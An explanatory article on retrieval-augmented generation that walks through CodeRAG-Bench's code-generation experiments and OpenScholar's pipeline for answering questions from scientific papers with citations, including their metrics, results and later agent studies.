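# Retrieval augmentation for code and scientific literature: CodeRAG-Bench and OpenScholar

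## How retrieval augmentation works, and Yih's part in the two projects

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a request and gives them to a language model together with the request. The model can then use those documents, as well as what it learned in training, to answer. Search engines that write an answer with links to web pages work this way.

Two 2024 research projects applied the technique to difficult material. CodeRAG-Bench is a collection of programming tasks for testing whether retrieved documents help a model write working code. OpenScholar is a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers and cites the ones it uses. Akari Asai, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, worked on both. Wen-tau Yih, a Meta researcher and co-author of the paper that gave RAG its name, helped conceive OpenScholar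 but is not an author of CodeRAG-Bench.

### What the weights leave out

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can produce from those numbers alone, so it includes nothing newer than the training data. If the maintainers of a programming library (a package of ready-made code that other programs call) rename a function a month later, the model can still write a plausible call to the old function, an error the programmer discovers when the program crashes. A company's private code was probably never in the training data at all. *CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) identifies changing public libraries and unseen private code as cases where parametric knowledge is insufficient.

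Recent science raises the same difficulty. When the University of Washington announced OpenScholar's publication in *Nature* on 4 February 2026, it noted that general-purpose models often have no access to papers that appeared after their training data was collected. Models also recall facts badly when those facts seldom occur in the training text, as is the case for much of the specialist literature. In *Interview with Akari Asai* (Scallan, 2026), Asai describes finding that even models with hundreds of billions of parameters struggled with such facts, at a time when most of the field expected larger models to fix the problem.

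This shows when a model is asked for references. A model trained on thousands of bibliographies can fabricate a reference by producing a plausible author, title and year for a paper that does not exist. An unsupported citation is harder to spot because the paper is real but does not back the claim. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built OpenScholar with the university, criticizes general-purpose systems for both problems in *Now in Nature* (2026), writing that they "often cite irrelevant work or invent sources outright".

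Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved documents to the model's input without changing its weights. If a software library changes, someone can replace the old documentation in the collection with the new, without retraining the model.

### From query to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the builders of a system collect documents, usually cut them into short passages, and index them so that a program can search them quickly. This indexed collection is the datastore. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that named the technique, used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

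When a query arrives, a component called the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best matches. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that puts this shortlist into a better order. The top few passages go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, write the whole process as one line:

*y*, **C** = *G*(*x*, *R*(*x*, **D**))

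In the formula, *x* is the query and **D** is the datastore. *R* is the retriever, and *R*(*x*, **D**) is the set of passages it finds for that query, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. *G* is the generator, which takes the query and those passages and returns the answer text, *y*, and a list **C** of citations, *c*₁ to *c*ₖ. Each citation corresponds to one of the retrieved passages.

If a system enforces that last condition, no citation can point to a paper that does not exist, because every passage came from a real document. But the formula doesn't require the passage to agree with the sentence that cites it. For code there is no **C**, since the output is just a program, and running it shows whether it works.

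The 2020 version was more intricate than most of what now goes by the name. Lewis and colleagues had the generator consider each retrieved passage *z* separately, and then added up the results, weighting each by how relevant the retriever judged the passage to be:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Suppose the retriever gives two passages weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the generator gives an answer a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second. The answer's overall probability is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69. Lewis and colleagues also trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes the query. The later, simpler practice is to paste the retrieved text into the prompt of an existing model. CodeRAG-Bench does this in its main experiments, placing the top five documents before the programming problem. This can be done with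 any model, but one that wasn't trained to use retrieved text may handle it poorly.

A model still draws on the knowledge stored in its weights when there are documents in the prompt. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on questions taken from Google searches and found that it answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This is useful in a quiz but a hazard in a scientific answer with citations, because a sentence can come from the weights and still cite an unrelated passage.

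### Matching words and matching meanings

The oldest retrievers still in common use match words. BM25, the standard one, scores a passage higher the more often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length. It is fast and needs no training, but it doesn't recognize synonyms. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020, with Yih as last author) gives the example of a question about who plays the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage with the answer calls Sauron a "villain", and a retriever that matches words has trouble connecting the two.

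Their alternative, dense retrieval, turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in this case), and trains the model so that texts which belong together get similar vectors. One neural network, *E*_Q, encodes the question *q*, and another, *E*_P, encodes the passage *p*. The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

sim(*q*, *p*) = *E*_Q(*q*)ᵀ *E*_P(*p*)

The score for a question and a passage is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in their vectors. For example, a question at (2, 1) scores 6 against a passage at (3, 0) and 3 against a passage at (0, 3), so the first passage ranks higher. Training uses questions paired with a passage that answers them. It raises the score of the right pair and lowers the scores of wrong ones, including one whose passage was chosen because it shares many words with the question but lacks the answer.

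On the Google questions, at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. On another dataset, SQuAD, BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions were looking at the passage and reused its words. So the better method depends on how much vocabulary the query and the document share. This is hard to predict for code, because a programmer may know the exact name of a function or may only be able to describe what it should do.

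The retrievers also differ in speed. Wang and colleagues timed a BM25 search at 0.02 milliseconds, a small dense model at 9.7 and a large one at 113.

A weakness of dense retrieval is that it encodes every passage before the question is known, so the same vector has to work for any question. A reranker processes the question and one passage together, so it can relate particular words in one to particular words in the other. But this requires a full run of the model for every pair. OpenScholar's datastore holds more than 230 million passages, so reranking all of them for each question is infeasible. Dense retrieval therefore first narrows the millions of passages to some hundreds, and the slower reranker then chooses among those.

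### How the projects keep score

**pass@1** is the share of problems for which a single generated program passes the tests. HumanEval, one of the datasets in CodeRAG-Bench, has 164 problems, so a model that writes one program for each and passes the tests on 82 scores 50%. Running tests is better than comparing the program's text with a reference solution, because two correct solutions may have hardly a line in common. The score's reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

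**NDCG@10** scores the retriever alone. It asks how near the top of the first ten results the relevant documents are. In CodeRAG-Bench the relevant ones are the canonical documents, those annotated as containing what is needed to solve a given problem. A relevant document at rank *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the total is then divided by the best total possible. With a single relevant document the best possible total is 1, so the arithmetic is short:

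| Rank of the one relevant document | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/log₂(3) ≈ 0.63 |
| 3 | 1/log₂(4) = 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/log₂(11) ≈ 0.29 |
| 11 or lower | 0 |

If there are only two relevant documents and they are ranked 1 and 3, their total is 1.5. The best possible total, from ranks 1 and 2, is about 1.63, so the score is 1.5 divided by 1.63, or 0.92. Wang and colleagues print these scores as percentages, so 0.5 appears as 50. A helpful document adds nothing to the score if nobody annotated it.

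**Citation recall, precision and F1** apply to OpenScholar's answers. Recall is the share of claims that have the support of their citations, counting only claims that call for a citation. Precision is the share of citations that are both relevant and needed. Take an answer with four claims and five citations. Three claims have proper support, so recall is 75%. Of the five citations, one goes with the fourth claim and is off the point, and another merely repeats what its neighbour already establishes. Three remain, and precision is 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

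2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 67%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. An answer that cited many references for every claim might reach 100% recall but only 10% precision. Its F1 would be 18%, while an ordinary average would be 55%. Asai and colleagues use F1 as OpenScholar's main measure of citation accuracy, but acknowledge that it may be too strict. It judges each sentence separately, and a sentence without a citation is often supported by the citation in a neighbouring sentence. F1 also doesn't measure whether claims are true, so a claim that accurately repeats a mistaken paper gets full marks.

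### Who did what

Asai led OpenScholar. The paper's contribution list credits Yih with project conception, along with Asai, Pang Wei Koh and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, and includes Yih among the seven advisers. Other people built the system, assembled the datastore, trained the models and collected the benchmark questions. The list credits everyone with testing the demo and editing the manuscript.

CodeRAG-Bench has seven authors. Zora Zhiruo Wang and Akari Asai contributed equally and are listed first; the other five are Daniel Fried, Graham Neubig, Yiqing Xie, Frank F. Xu and Xinyan Velocity Yu. The conference version (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025 with the same seven authors. Asai and Neubig also co-wrote OpenScholar.

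Yih is connected to CodeRAG-Bench through earlier work that it draws on. CodeRAG-Bench takes the idea of RAG from the 2020 paper, which Yih co-wrote with eleven others. One of its test datasets is DS-1000, a set of a thousand data-science problems published in 2023 that Yih and Fried helped create.

Yih is now a research scientist at FAIR, the research group within Meta Superintelligence Labs, in Seattle, and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. According to a personal web page, Yih currently studies groups of AI agents that do research and keep a shared memory of it. Yih expects to ground such systems in the scientific literature, which would be a return to the earlier work on retrieval.

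### The argument the projects put to the test

In March 2024, Asai, Yih and five others argued in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong et al., 2024) that models with a datastore should replace purely parametric ones as the next generation of language models. Besides reducing errors and stale knowledge, they argued, retrieval lets readers check an answer against the passages behind it. It also lets the owner of a datastore remove private or copyrighted text, which is very hard to remove from a model's weights. And a model can be smaller if it doesn't have to memorise everything. On factual questions, models with retrieval had outperformed models many times their size.

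Most of that evidence came from question answering, often with Wikipedia as the datastore, and this narrow base was the weakest part of the case. A factual question tends to resemble the passage that answers it, so a retriever that looks for similar text will usually find something useful. A reasoning problem may not resemble the text that would help with it, and Asai and colleagues report only marginal gains on such tasks. The second obstacle they see is the common practice of adding passages to the prompt of a model that has already been trained. Irrelevant text can distract the model, and it may write things the passages do not support. The third is that searching a very large datastore takes a great deal of computing power, and the field had built few tools for it.

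Retrieval has become widely used since then, but that does not show how well it works on a given task. The position paper leaves open whether retrieval helps much outside tasks that depend on looking up facts, and it warns that models may still hallucinate even with retrieval. Writing code is a good test of the first point, because a model can retrieve an entirely relevant page of documentation and still have to work out the program itself.

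## When retrieved documents help a model write code

CodeRAG-Bench tests models under three conditions: with no documents, with the canonical or "gold" documents, and with the documents a retriever finds. The first score measures what the model can do using only its parametric knowledge, and the second estimates what a perfect retriever would add. Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from eight existing datasets, all in Python. They compared ten retrievers (BM25, seven open dense models and two commercial ones) and ten generators, from the small open model StarCoder2-7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

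### The problems and their gold documents

The basic problems resemble interview questions and mostly need only Python's built-in operations. Open-domain problems need libraries. DS-1000 covers seven data-science libraries, such as pandas, and ODEX covers 79 libraries of many kinds. Repository-level problems depend on a whole project's code. In RepoEval, the model writes a function missing from a repository. In SWE-bench, it receives an issue, which is a real bug report or request from GitHub, and has to edit the project's files so that the tests pass. CodeSearchNet is used to test only retrieval.

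| Type | Dataset | Problems | Gold document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | HumanEval | 164 | the problem with its solution |
| Basic | MBPP | 500 | the problem with its solution |
| Basic | LiveCodeBench | 400 | none |
| Open-domain | DS-1000 | 1,000 | documentation of the functions needed |
| Open-domain | ODEX | 945 | documentation of the functions needed |
| Repository | RepoEval | 373 | 20-line snippets of the missing function |
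| Repository | SWE-bench-Lite | 300 | the files to be edited |
| Code search | CodeSearchNet (Python) | 22,177 | the matching function |

The "gold" documents therefore differ greatly between benchmarks. On HumanEval and MBPP, the gold document is the answer, so Wang and colleagues removed the answers from the collection before testing retrieval in their main experiments. On DS-1000, it is a page or two of a manual. On SWE-bench, it is the set of files the developers changed in their own fix, so the model is given the files to edit but still has to work out the changes.

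The datastore holds about 25 million documents: 23.5 million posts from the question site StackOverflow, 1.7 million GitHub files, 79,400 tutorial pages, 34,000 pages of library documentation and 1,100 solved problems. In the main experiments, the retriever searches only the source that suits the task, such as the documentation for DS-1000. In a separate set of experiments, it can search all five sources.

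Only a few of the models went through all three conditions. Wang and colleagues paired four retrievers, one of them also with a reranker, with StarCoder2-7B, DeepSeekCoder-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and used GPT-4o in place of GPT-3.5-turbo on SWE-bench. Some of the results, as percentages of problems solved:

| Dataset and model | No retrieval | Retrieved | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Lite, GPT-4o | 2.3 | 6.7–21.7 | 30.7 |
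| RepoEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 23.9 | 30.8–49.6 | 39.1 |
| RepoEval, StarCoder2-7B | 26.5 | 36.7–53.9 | 42.0 |
| DS-1000, StarCoder2-7B | 29.2 | 33.4–36.7 | 30.0 |
| DS-1000, DeepSeekCoder-7B | 41.4 | 35.5–36.6 | 43.2 |
| DS-1000, GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.7 | 36.7–37.4 | 42.9 |

### Code from the same project

Retrieval helped most when the task depended on code the model could not have predicted. GPT-4o solved 2.3% of the 300 SWE-bench-Lite issues with no retrieved files, 21.7% with retrieved and reranked files, and 30.7% with the gold files. The paper's text puts the gains at 27.4 points for gold files and 21 for retrieval, but its table gives 28.4 and 19.4. These scores come from a majority vote over 21 attempts at each issue. Without that procedure, GPT-4o stayed at 1–2%.

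Among the other models, GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 6.3% with the gold files, and none of the remaining eight passed 0.7%. Seeing the right file helps a model only if it is able to repair the code.

These scores are now out of date. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 screened issues, as saturated, with models such as GPT-5 solving over 70%. They also measured how much different kinds of correct information help a coding agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, running commands to search, read, edit and test files. Telling the agent exactly where to edit raised its success at fixing bugs from 23.2% to 37.1%. Giving it a test that reproduced the bug raised its success to 67.3%, mainly because issue reports are vague and the test specifies what the fix must do. The gold files in CodeRAG-Bench therefore show the upper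 limit of what a model gains from finding the right place to edit, and a different kind of document could have raised the score further.

On RepoEval, models could do better with retrieved snippets than with the annotated "gold" ones. OpenAI's embedding model usually ranked the gold snippet near the top (its NDCG@10 was 93.0), and the prompt also included four more pieces of the same repository. Wang and colleagues think this extra context made the difference. Documents from outside sources did not have the same effect. GPT-4o solved 32.4% of the problems with no retrieved text, 62.2% with local code, and 54.2% with both local code and outside documents. With outside documents alone, it solved 30.3%. StarCoder2-7B's score fell only from 51.2% to 50.9% when the prompt included outside documents as well as local code.

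Later work supports the advantage of local code. Li and colleagues listed the functions that correct fixes call, excluding Python's and Go's own, and found that 82% belonged to the repository and 18% to outside libraries. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) found that, within the repository, the surrounding code and descriptions of usable functions helped, while snippets that merely looked similar often added noise. But the choice of tasks favours local code. As *BeyondSWE* (2026) points out, most benchmarks in the SWE-bench tradition assume that the repository holds the main information needed to solve the problem.

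### Libraries the model already knows

Retrieval did the clearest harm on DS-1000. Documentation raised StarCoder2-7B's score from 29.2% to as much as 36.7%, but GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 43.7% to about 37%, and DeepSeekCoder-7B's fell by a similar amount. Wang and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already memorised the common libraries, so the documentation added little.

That would explain why documentation didn't help, but not why it hurt. With the gold pages, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell by less than a point and DeepSeekCoder-7B's rose by nearly two, so most of the damage came from retrieving the wrong pages. StarCoder2-7B's gain is harder to explain. It did best with the pages BM25 retrieved, better even than with the gold pages, although BM25 had the worst ranking score of all ten retrievers on this dataset. The model's gain probably came from something other than the documentation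 of the functions it needed.

To test the idea about memorised libraries, Wang and colleagues selected the ODEX problems that use the 20 least common libraries and called this subset ODEX-hard. Gold documentation didn't help GPT-4o on ODEX as a whole, but it raised the model's score on ODEX-hard from 20.7% to 27.6%, a gain they present among their main findings. The paper doesn't give the number of problems in the subset, but every reported score is a multiple of 1/29, which implies that there were 29. GPT-4o therefore went from six correct programs to eight. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only two problems and one program was sampled for each. With retrieved pages, GPT-3.5-turbo went from five correct programs to between four and seven, depending on the retriever.

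*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tested 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries: Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. The model saw a few lines of code and the expected output and had to supply the missing call. Documentation improved results by 83% to 220%. These gains are an upper limit, as Chen and colleagues intended, because they built each task from a code example and left that example in the documentation. This choice also partly explains why they found that examples help more than descriptions or parameter lists.

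CodeRAG-Bench gives some independent evidence that examples help. On ODEX, GPT-4o scored 44.6% without retrieval, 47.6% with library documentation and 49.2% with solved programming problems. The solved problems were only sometimes relevant, but they could still show how to call a library correctly.

### Wrong pages and wasted pages

A bad result can come from a retriever that finds the wrong document or a generator that misuses the right one. Retrieval scores identify the first problem. All ten retrievers had an NDCG@10 of 98 or more on HumanEval, as expected when the gold document repeats the question. On library documentation, the best score was 33.1 for DS-1000 and 37.1 for ODEX, while BM25 scored 5.2 and 6.7.

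In one ODEX problem, retrieving the wrong page led the model to write a wrong program. The task was to find the data that two series, s1 and s2, have in common, which is a simple operation in pandas. The retrieved text described a function for joining "segmentations" in an image-processing library. Its arguments happened to also be named s1 and s2, and the model called that function.

Generators also failed when given the right document. On MBPP the gold document contains a complete working solution, yet GPT-4o's score rose only from 79.4% without it to 81.4% with it. Command-R, a model optimised for RAG, went from 37.2% to 37.8%. The prompt format may partly explain this, because Wang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt with no instructions. Format clearly distorted some of the other scores. Claude 3 Sonnet got 0.5% on RepoEval in every condition because Claude models mostly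 explained the unfinished code instead of completing it. But the appendix also describes models copying functions from the retrieved text, sometimes overwriting the function they were supposed to write, and producing needlessly complicated programs.

Ranking scores don't measure how useful the documents are to the generator. On SWE-bench-Lite, BM25 and OpenAI's embedding model had almost the same NDCG@10, 43.0 and 43.3, but GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the issues with BM25's files and 21.0% with OpenAI's. Voyage's code model scored only 29.1, but GPT-4o solved 15.7% of the issues with its files, more than twice as many as with BM25's.

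The amount of retrieved text also matters. Five documents usually worked better than one, two or ten. When documents were long, passages of 200 to 800 tokens (word-like units of text) tended to work best. On HumanEval, a model scored 3.7% when given whole GitHub files and 30.5% when given only the opening chunk of each file. Splitting documents into chunks before the search worked even better for three of the four sources tested.

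Using a reranker to choose the best chunk from each document, rather than taking the first one, lowered the HumanEval score from 29.3% to 9.1% with library documentation and from 27.4% to 9.1% with tutorials. The same reranker, applied to whole search results, cut GPT-3.5-turbo's HumanEval score from 73.8% to 64.0% but slightly improved results on RepoEval and SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that current rerankers were of limited use for code, though they tested only one.

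Later work has also found that agents can retrieve the right code without using it well. In *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code needed to resolve 1,136 issues from 66 repositories. Agents often opened the relevant code but failed to use it in the fix. In *RepoNav* (2026), an agent did better when search results were organised around files, even with the same index and retriever. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) reports that material from earlier tasks helps an agent only if it is compact and well chosen, and that other material can make the agent perform worse.

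### Answers in the datastore

GPT-4o's HumanEval score rose from 75.6% to 95.1% when Wang and colleagues allowed retrieval from all five sources, which evidently included the solutions. They take results like this as a sign that a model can pick out the useful content from a mixture of texts. But with BM25 retrieving from solved problems alone, StarCoder2-7B scored 97.6%, compared with 43.9% in the experiment that had removed the answers.

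StackOverflow posts raised GPT-4o's score to 91.5%. Wang and colleagues again read the retrieved posts and tutorials and found that many discussed the same programming problem and could give away the answer. Such a post would be useful to a programmer, but the gain is weak evidence that retrieval helps with new problems. Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because library documentation also raised the score, to 90.9%, and Wang and colleagues say that sources other than posts and tutorials seldom contained anything relevant to these problems. They don't explain why the documentation helped.

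LiveCodeBench is a better guide to performance on new problems because its problems were published after the models' training data ended. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 35.3% without retrieval and between 33.5% and 35.8% with other solved problems retrieved, so retrieval had practically no effect.

### Finding a function and finding what to change

High scores on CodeSearchNet and HumanEval made code search look closer to solved than it is. CoIR, a 2025 collection, brings many code-search datasets into one format. According to *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), CoIR and its predecessors mainly test whether a retriever can match a description to an isolated snippet. A real request may require changes in several places, among many similar pieces of code, and may not describe any of those places.

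Zhang and colleagues built a test of this from past changes to 632 repositories. The query is the original request, the datastore is the repository just before the change, and the right answers are the code chunks the developers edited, about ten per request. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong dense retriever, scored an NDCG@10 of 71.7 on traditional code search and 20.3 on this task. It scored 34.4 when the target also included code useful to read before making the change. One request to Django, a web framework, required editing a single chunk, but 58 chunks were relevant to understanding the request.

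Training the same retriever on other projects' change requests raised the two lower scores to 32.8 and 50.2 but lowered its score on traditional search to 63.0. So some of the weakness comes from training on the wrong kind of search. The results support the warning in CodeRAG-Bench that retrievers perform poorly outside the easy datasets, and extend it to eleven programming languages.

### A prebuilt index or an agent with grep

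CodeRAG-Bench retrieves documents once, before the model generates code. A coding agent can search, read a file, find an unfamiliar name in it and search again. Many agents do this with grep, a command that finds exact strings and needs no index. If searching this way works well enough, there is less reason to build a datastore of the repository.

Exact matching works better for code than for ordinary prose because programs refer to things by fixed names. In *Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; no authors shared with CodeRAG-Bench), models wrote their own keyword searches while completing unfinished code. The simplest version performed about as well as a retriever that maps the connections between parts of a program. In a repository of 754,000 lines, a search took 1.45 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds for the index-based methods. An improved version produced 7%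 to 16% more exact-match completions than the best competitor on one benchmark.

Agents seem to favour grep when they have a choice. In a pilot with 20 SWE-bench tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) gave an agent an optional tool for tracing which functions call which, and the agent seldom used it. On SWE-bench-Lite, an agent that searches a graph of the code scored 23.7 points lower than a grep-first agent. The figures appear to measure success at locating the right functions rather than fixing the issue.

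Adding an index to an agent that already has grep is a fairer test of what the index contributes. Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Code Isn't Memory*, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks in three languages. The agent solved 50.4% of the tasks with the index and 41.9% without it, a statistically significant difference. With the index, at least one of the first five files it turned to was a right one in 84.5% of cases, up from 44.3%. But OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on grep, solved 45.3% with the same model, which was not significantly different from the indexed agent's result. OpenCode also found a right file in 75.3% of cases, so the gain from adding the index may largely reflect how poorly the original agent searched without it. Bhola and colleagues work for the company that makes the indexed agent.

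The smallest effect was in GitHub's Copilot coding agent, a widely used product. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (GitHub, March 2026) announced that the agent could now search by meaning as well as by exact text. In GitHub's own tests, this reduced the time taken by 2% and did not change the quality of the work.

The index does much better in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on 720 questions about 15 repositories. Agents with a prebuilt index answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for agents without one, and cost less than half as much per correct answer. In the setup without an index, a main agent handed the search to a subagent and received only a summary, and 41.8% of this design's failures occurred at the hand-off. The result is therefore stronger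 evidence against that way of delegating than against grep. The gap ranged from 5.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49.6 with Gemini 3 Flash, and it tended to be smaller in larger repositories.

No method is best across all these results. The evidence for using an index is strongest for answering questions about a repository without changing it. For fixing issues, a capable agent with grep does nearly as well as one with an index. Good starting points still help. In a small pilot with 45 samples, *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) found that agents located more of the right files, with less searching, when they started from retrieved files instead of random ones. Starting from gold files helped considerably more.

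Most of these comparisons also use well-known public projects, so they may overstate how well agents do when they search for themselves. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote the repositories in SWE-bench Verified so that the programs behaved the same but looked different. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and more than 80% of the extra steps that agents took went into exploring the code and finding the right place. An agent that partly remembers a project knows which names to search for, but it lacks that help in a company's private code, where an index might help more than these benchmarks suggest.

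## How OpenScholar finds papers and writes a cited answer

Searching for exact words works less well for papers than for code, because scientists often describe one idea in several ways. OpenScholar therefore relies on an index built in advance. It adds results from two outside search services, reranks the combined results, and then has the generator revise its draft.

One of the test questions is how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles, that is, how to slow a tiny particle that a laser beam holds in mid-air. Asai and colleagues print both an expert's answer and OpenScholar's, so this question is a good example to follow through the system.

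### Finding the passages

The datastore comes from peS2o, a collection of open-access papers. OpenScholar splits the main text of each paper into 250-word blocks and puts the paper's title before each one, so that a passage from the middle of a paper still indicates its subject. The released version has about 234 million passages from papers up to October 2024. The main experiments used an older version that ends in January 2023.

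OpenScholar gets candidate passages for the nanoparticle question from three places. The first is the datastore, from which a dense retriever with 110 million parameters returns the top 100 passages. Asai and colleagues made this retriever by further training an existing one, Contriever, mostly on scientific text.

Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, supplies more candidates. It handles long questions badly, so the generator turns the question into keywords, which here might be "levitated nanoparticle" and "feedback cooling". For each keyword, the system takes the abstracts of the ten most cited papers. Finally, it searches the web with the original question, restricted to academic sites such as PubMed, and takes the top ten results, including the full text of any that are open access.

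A reranker with 340 million parameters then scores all the passages found so far, which number more than 100 and sometimes as many as a thousand. To create its training data, the language model Llama 3 70B wrote queries based on abstracts and graded the passages retrieved for them from 1 to 5. Passages graded 4 or 5 served as good examples and those graded 1 or 2 as bad ones.

The final selection includes at most three passages from any one paper, so that a long paper can't fill the prompt. The system also adds a weight for citation counts to the reranker's score. This favours established work over recent papers, but it doesn't reliably find the most important paper on a topic. Asai (2024), in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, warns that OpenScholar may cite a paper that mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it. When asked about large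 foundation models in robotics, it cited a model with 307 million parameters, although one with 55 billion existed.

### Drafting and revising

The generator model receives the ten best passages and writes a draft with citation markers pointing to particular passages. It then writes up to three comments on the draft. For the nanoparticle question, one comment might be that the draft covers cooling with an optical cavity but omits feedback methods. If a comment is about missing content, the model also writes a new search query, and retrieval runs again.

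The model then deals with the comments one at a time:

*y*ₖ = *G*(*x*, *y*ₖ₋₁, *f*ₖ, **P**)

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₖ₋₁ is the previous version of the answer, *f*ₖ is the next comment, and **P** is the set of passages, including any new ones. With three comments, the first draft *y*₀ becomes *y*₁, *y*₂ and then *y*₃. All the comments refer to the first draft. Writing new comments after each revision would take longer, and Asai and colleagues found that the original comments usually addressed different problems already.

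Last, the generator checks whether the retrieved passages support each claim that needs a citation, and adds any missing citations. Because it adds them to sentences it has already written, this step works only if the generator can judge whether a passage supports a claim.

The whole process took 1.5 minutes on average with GPT-4o as the generator and 0.9 minutes with OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter model. The experts who answered the same questions took 57 minutes on average.

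### Training a small model on the pipeline's output

Few datasets contain cited answers that draw on many papers, so Asai and colleagues generated their own examples. They selected 10,000 papers published after 2017 and had Llama 3.1 70B write a literature question based on each abstract. The same model then answered the questions using the full pipeline, and the team saved its first drafts, comments, revisions and final answers.

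Llama also filtered the results. It compared each final answer with the first draft and rated the first draft better about 20% of the time, because repeated revision had made the final answer redundant or over-edited. That figure is based on a model's ratings of its own work, but it does indicate that more revision isn't always better. Llama then graded the better version of each answer on organization and on factual and citation accuracy, and only answers that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 on both went into the training data.

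The smaller Llama 3.1 8B learned from these examples to answer questions, comment on drafts and revise them in response to comments. Asai and colleagues mixed in other scientific and general training data, for a total of about 130,000 examples, to produce OpenScholar-8B. One aim was for the model to write a good answer the first time, without needing the comments.

### Which parts matter

Asai and colleagues removed OpenScholar's parts one at a time and tested the system on 100 computer science questions to see what each part contributes. Citation F1 measures how well the citations support the claims.

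| Version | 8B: correctness | 8B: citation F1 | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| No reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| No feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| No citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |
| No special training | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |

Reranking matters most. Without it, the 8B system loses almost 20 points of citation F1 but less than two points of correctness, probably because the model can still write a reasonable answer from its parametric knowledge when the passages are poor, but has little it can properly cite.

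The feedback step improves both correctness and citation F1 for GPT-4o. For the 8B model, removing it barely changes correctness and slightly raises citation F1, perhaps because training had already taught the model what the feedback would otherwise supply. Asai and colleagues also report that GPT-4o made better use of feedback. But with only 100 questions, differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

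Special training also lets the small model use more passages. The original Llama 3.1 8B accepts very long prompts, but its answers got worse with more than ten passages, and its citation F1 fell as low as 10. OpenScholar-8B still performed well with 20 passages.

### ScholarQABench and its scores

Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench to test systems on questions that require several papers. It includes three older datasets, in which a single paper is enough, and four new ones with 2,967 questions in total:

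| Dataset | Field | Questions | What experts wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS | computer science | 100 | questions and scoring rubrics |
| ScholarQA-Multi | computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | questions and full answers |
| ScholarQA-Bio | biomedicine | 1,451 | questions only |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | neuroscience | 1,308 | questions only |

The benchmark has no reference answers for 93% of the new questions and scores only the citations in responses to those questions. The correctness scores come from the 100 computer science questions.

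Each of these has a rubric listing an average of 4.4 items that a good answer should contain. An item is either a "must-have" or a "nice-to-have", and must-haves count double. A GPT-4 model grades each item from 0 to 1. Suppose a rubric has two must-haves and one nice-to-have, and an answer fully covers one must-have, half covers the other and omits the nice-to-have. Its rubric score is (2 + 1 + 0)/5, or 60%. The rubric score makes up 60% of the final score, and the other 40% comes from general criteria: length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources. If the answer gets 80% on those, its final score is (0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 80) = 68.

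| System | Correctness | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | $0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 46.7 | $0.0001 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | $0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | $0.05 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | $0.30–2.30 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | $0.002 |

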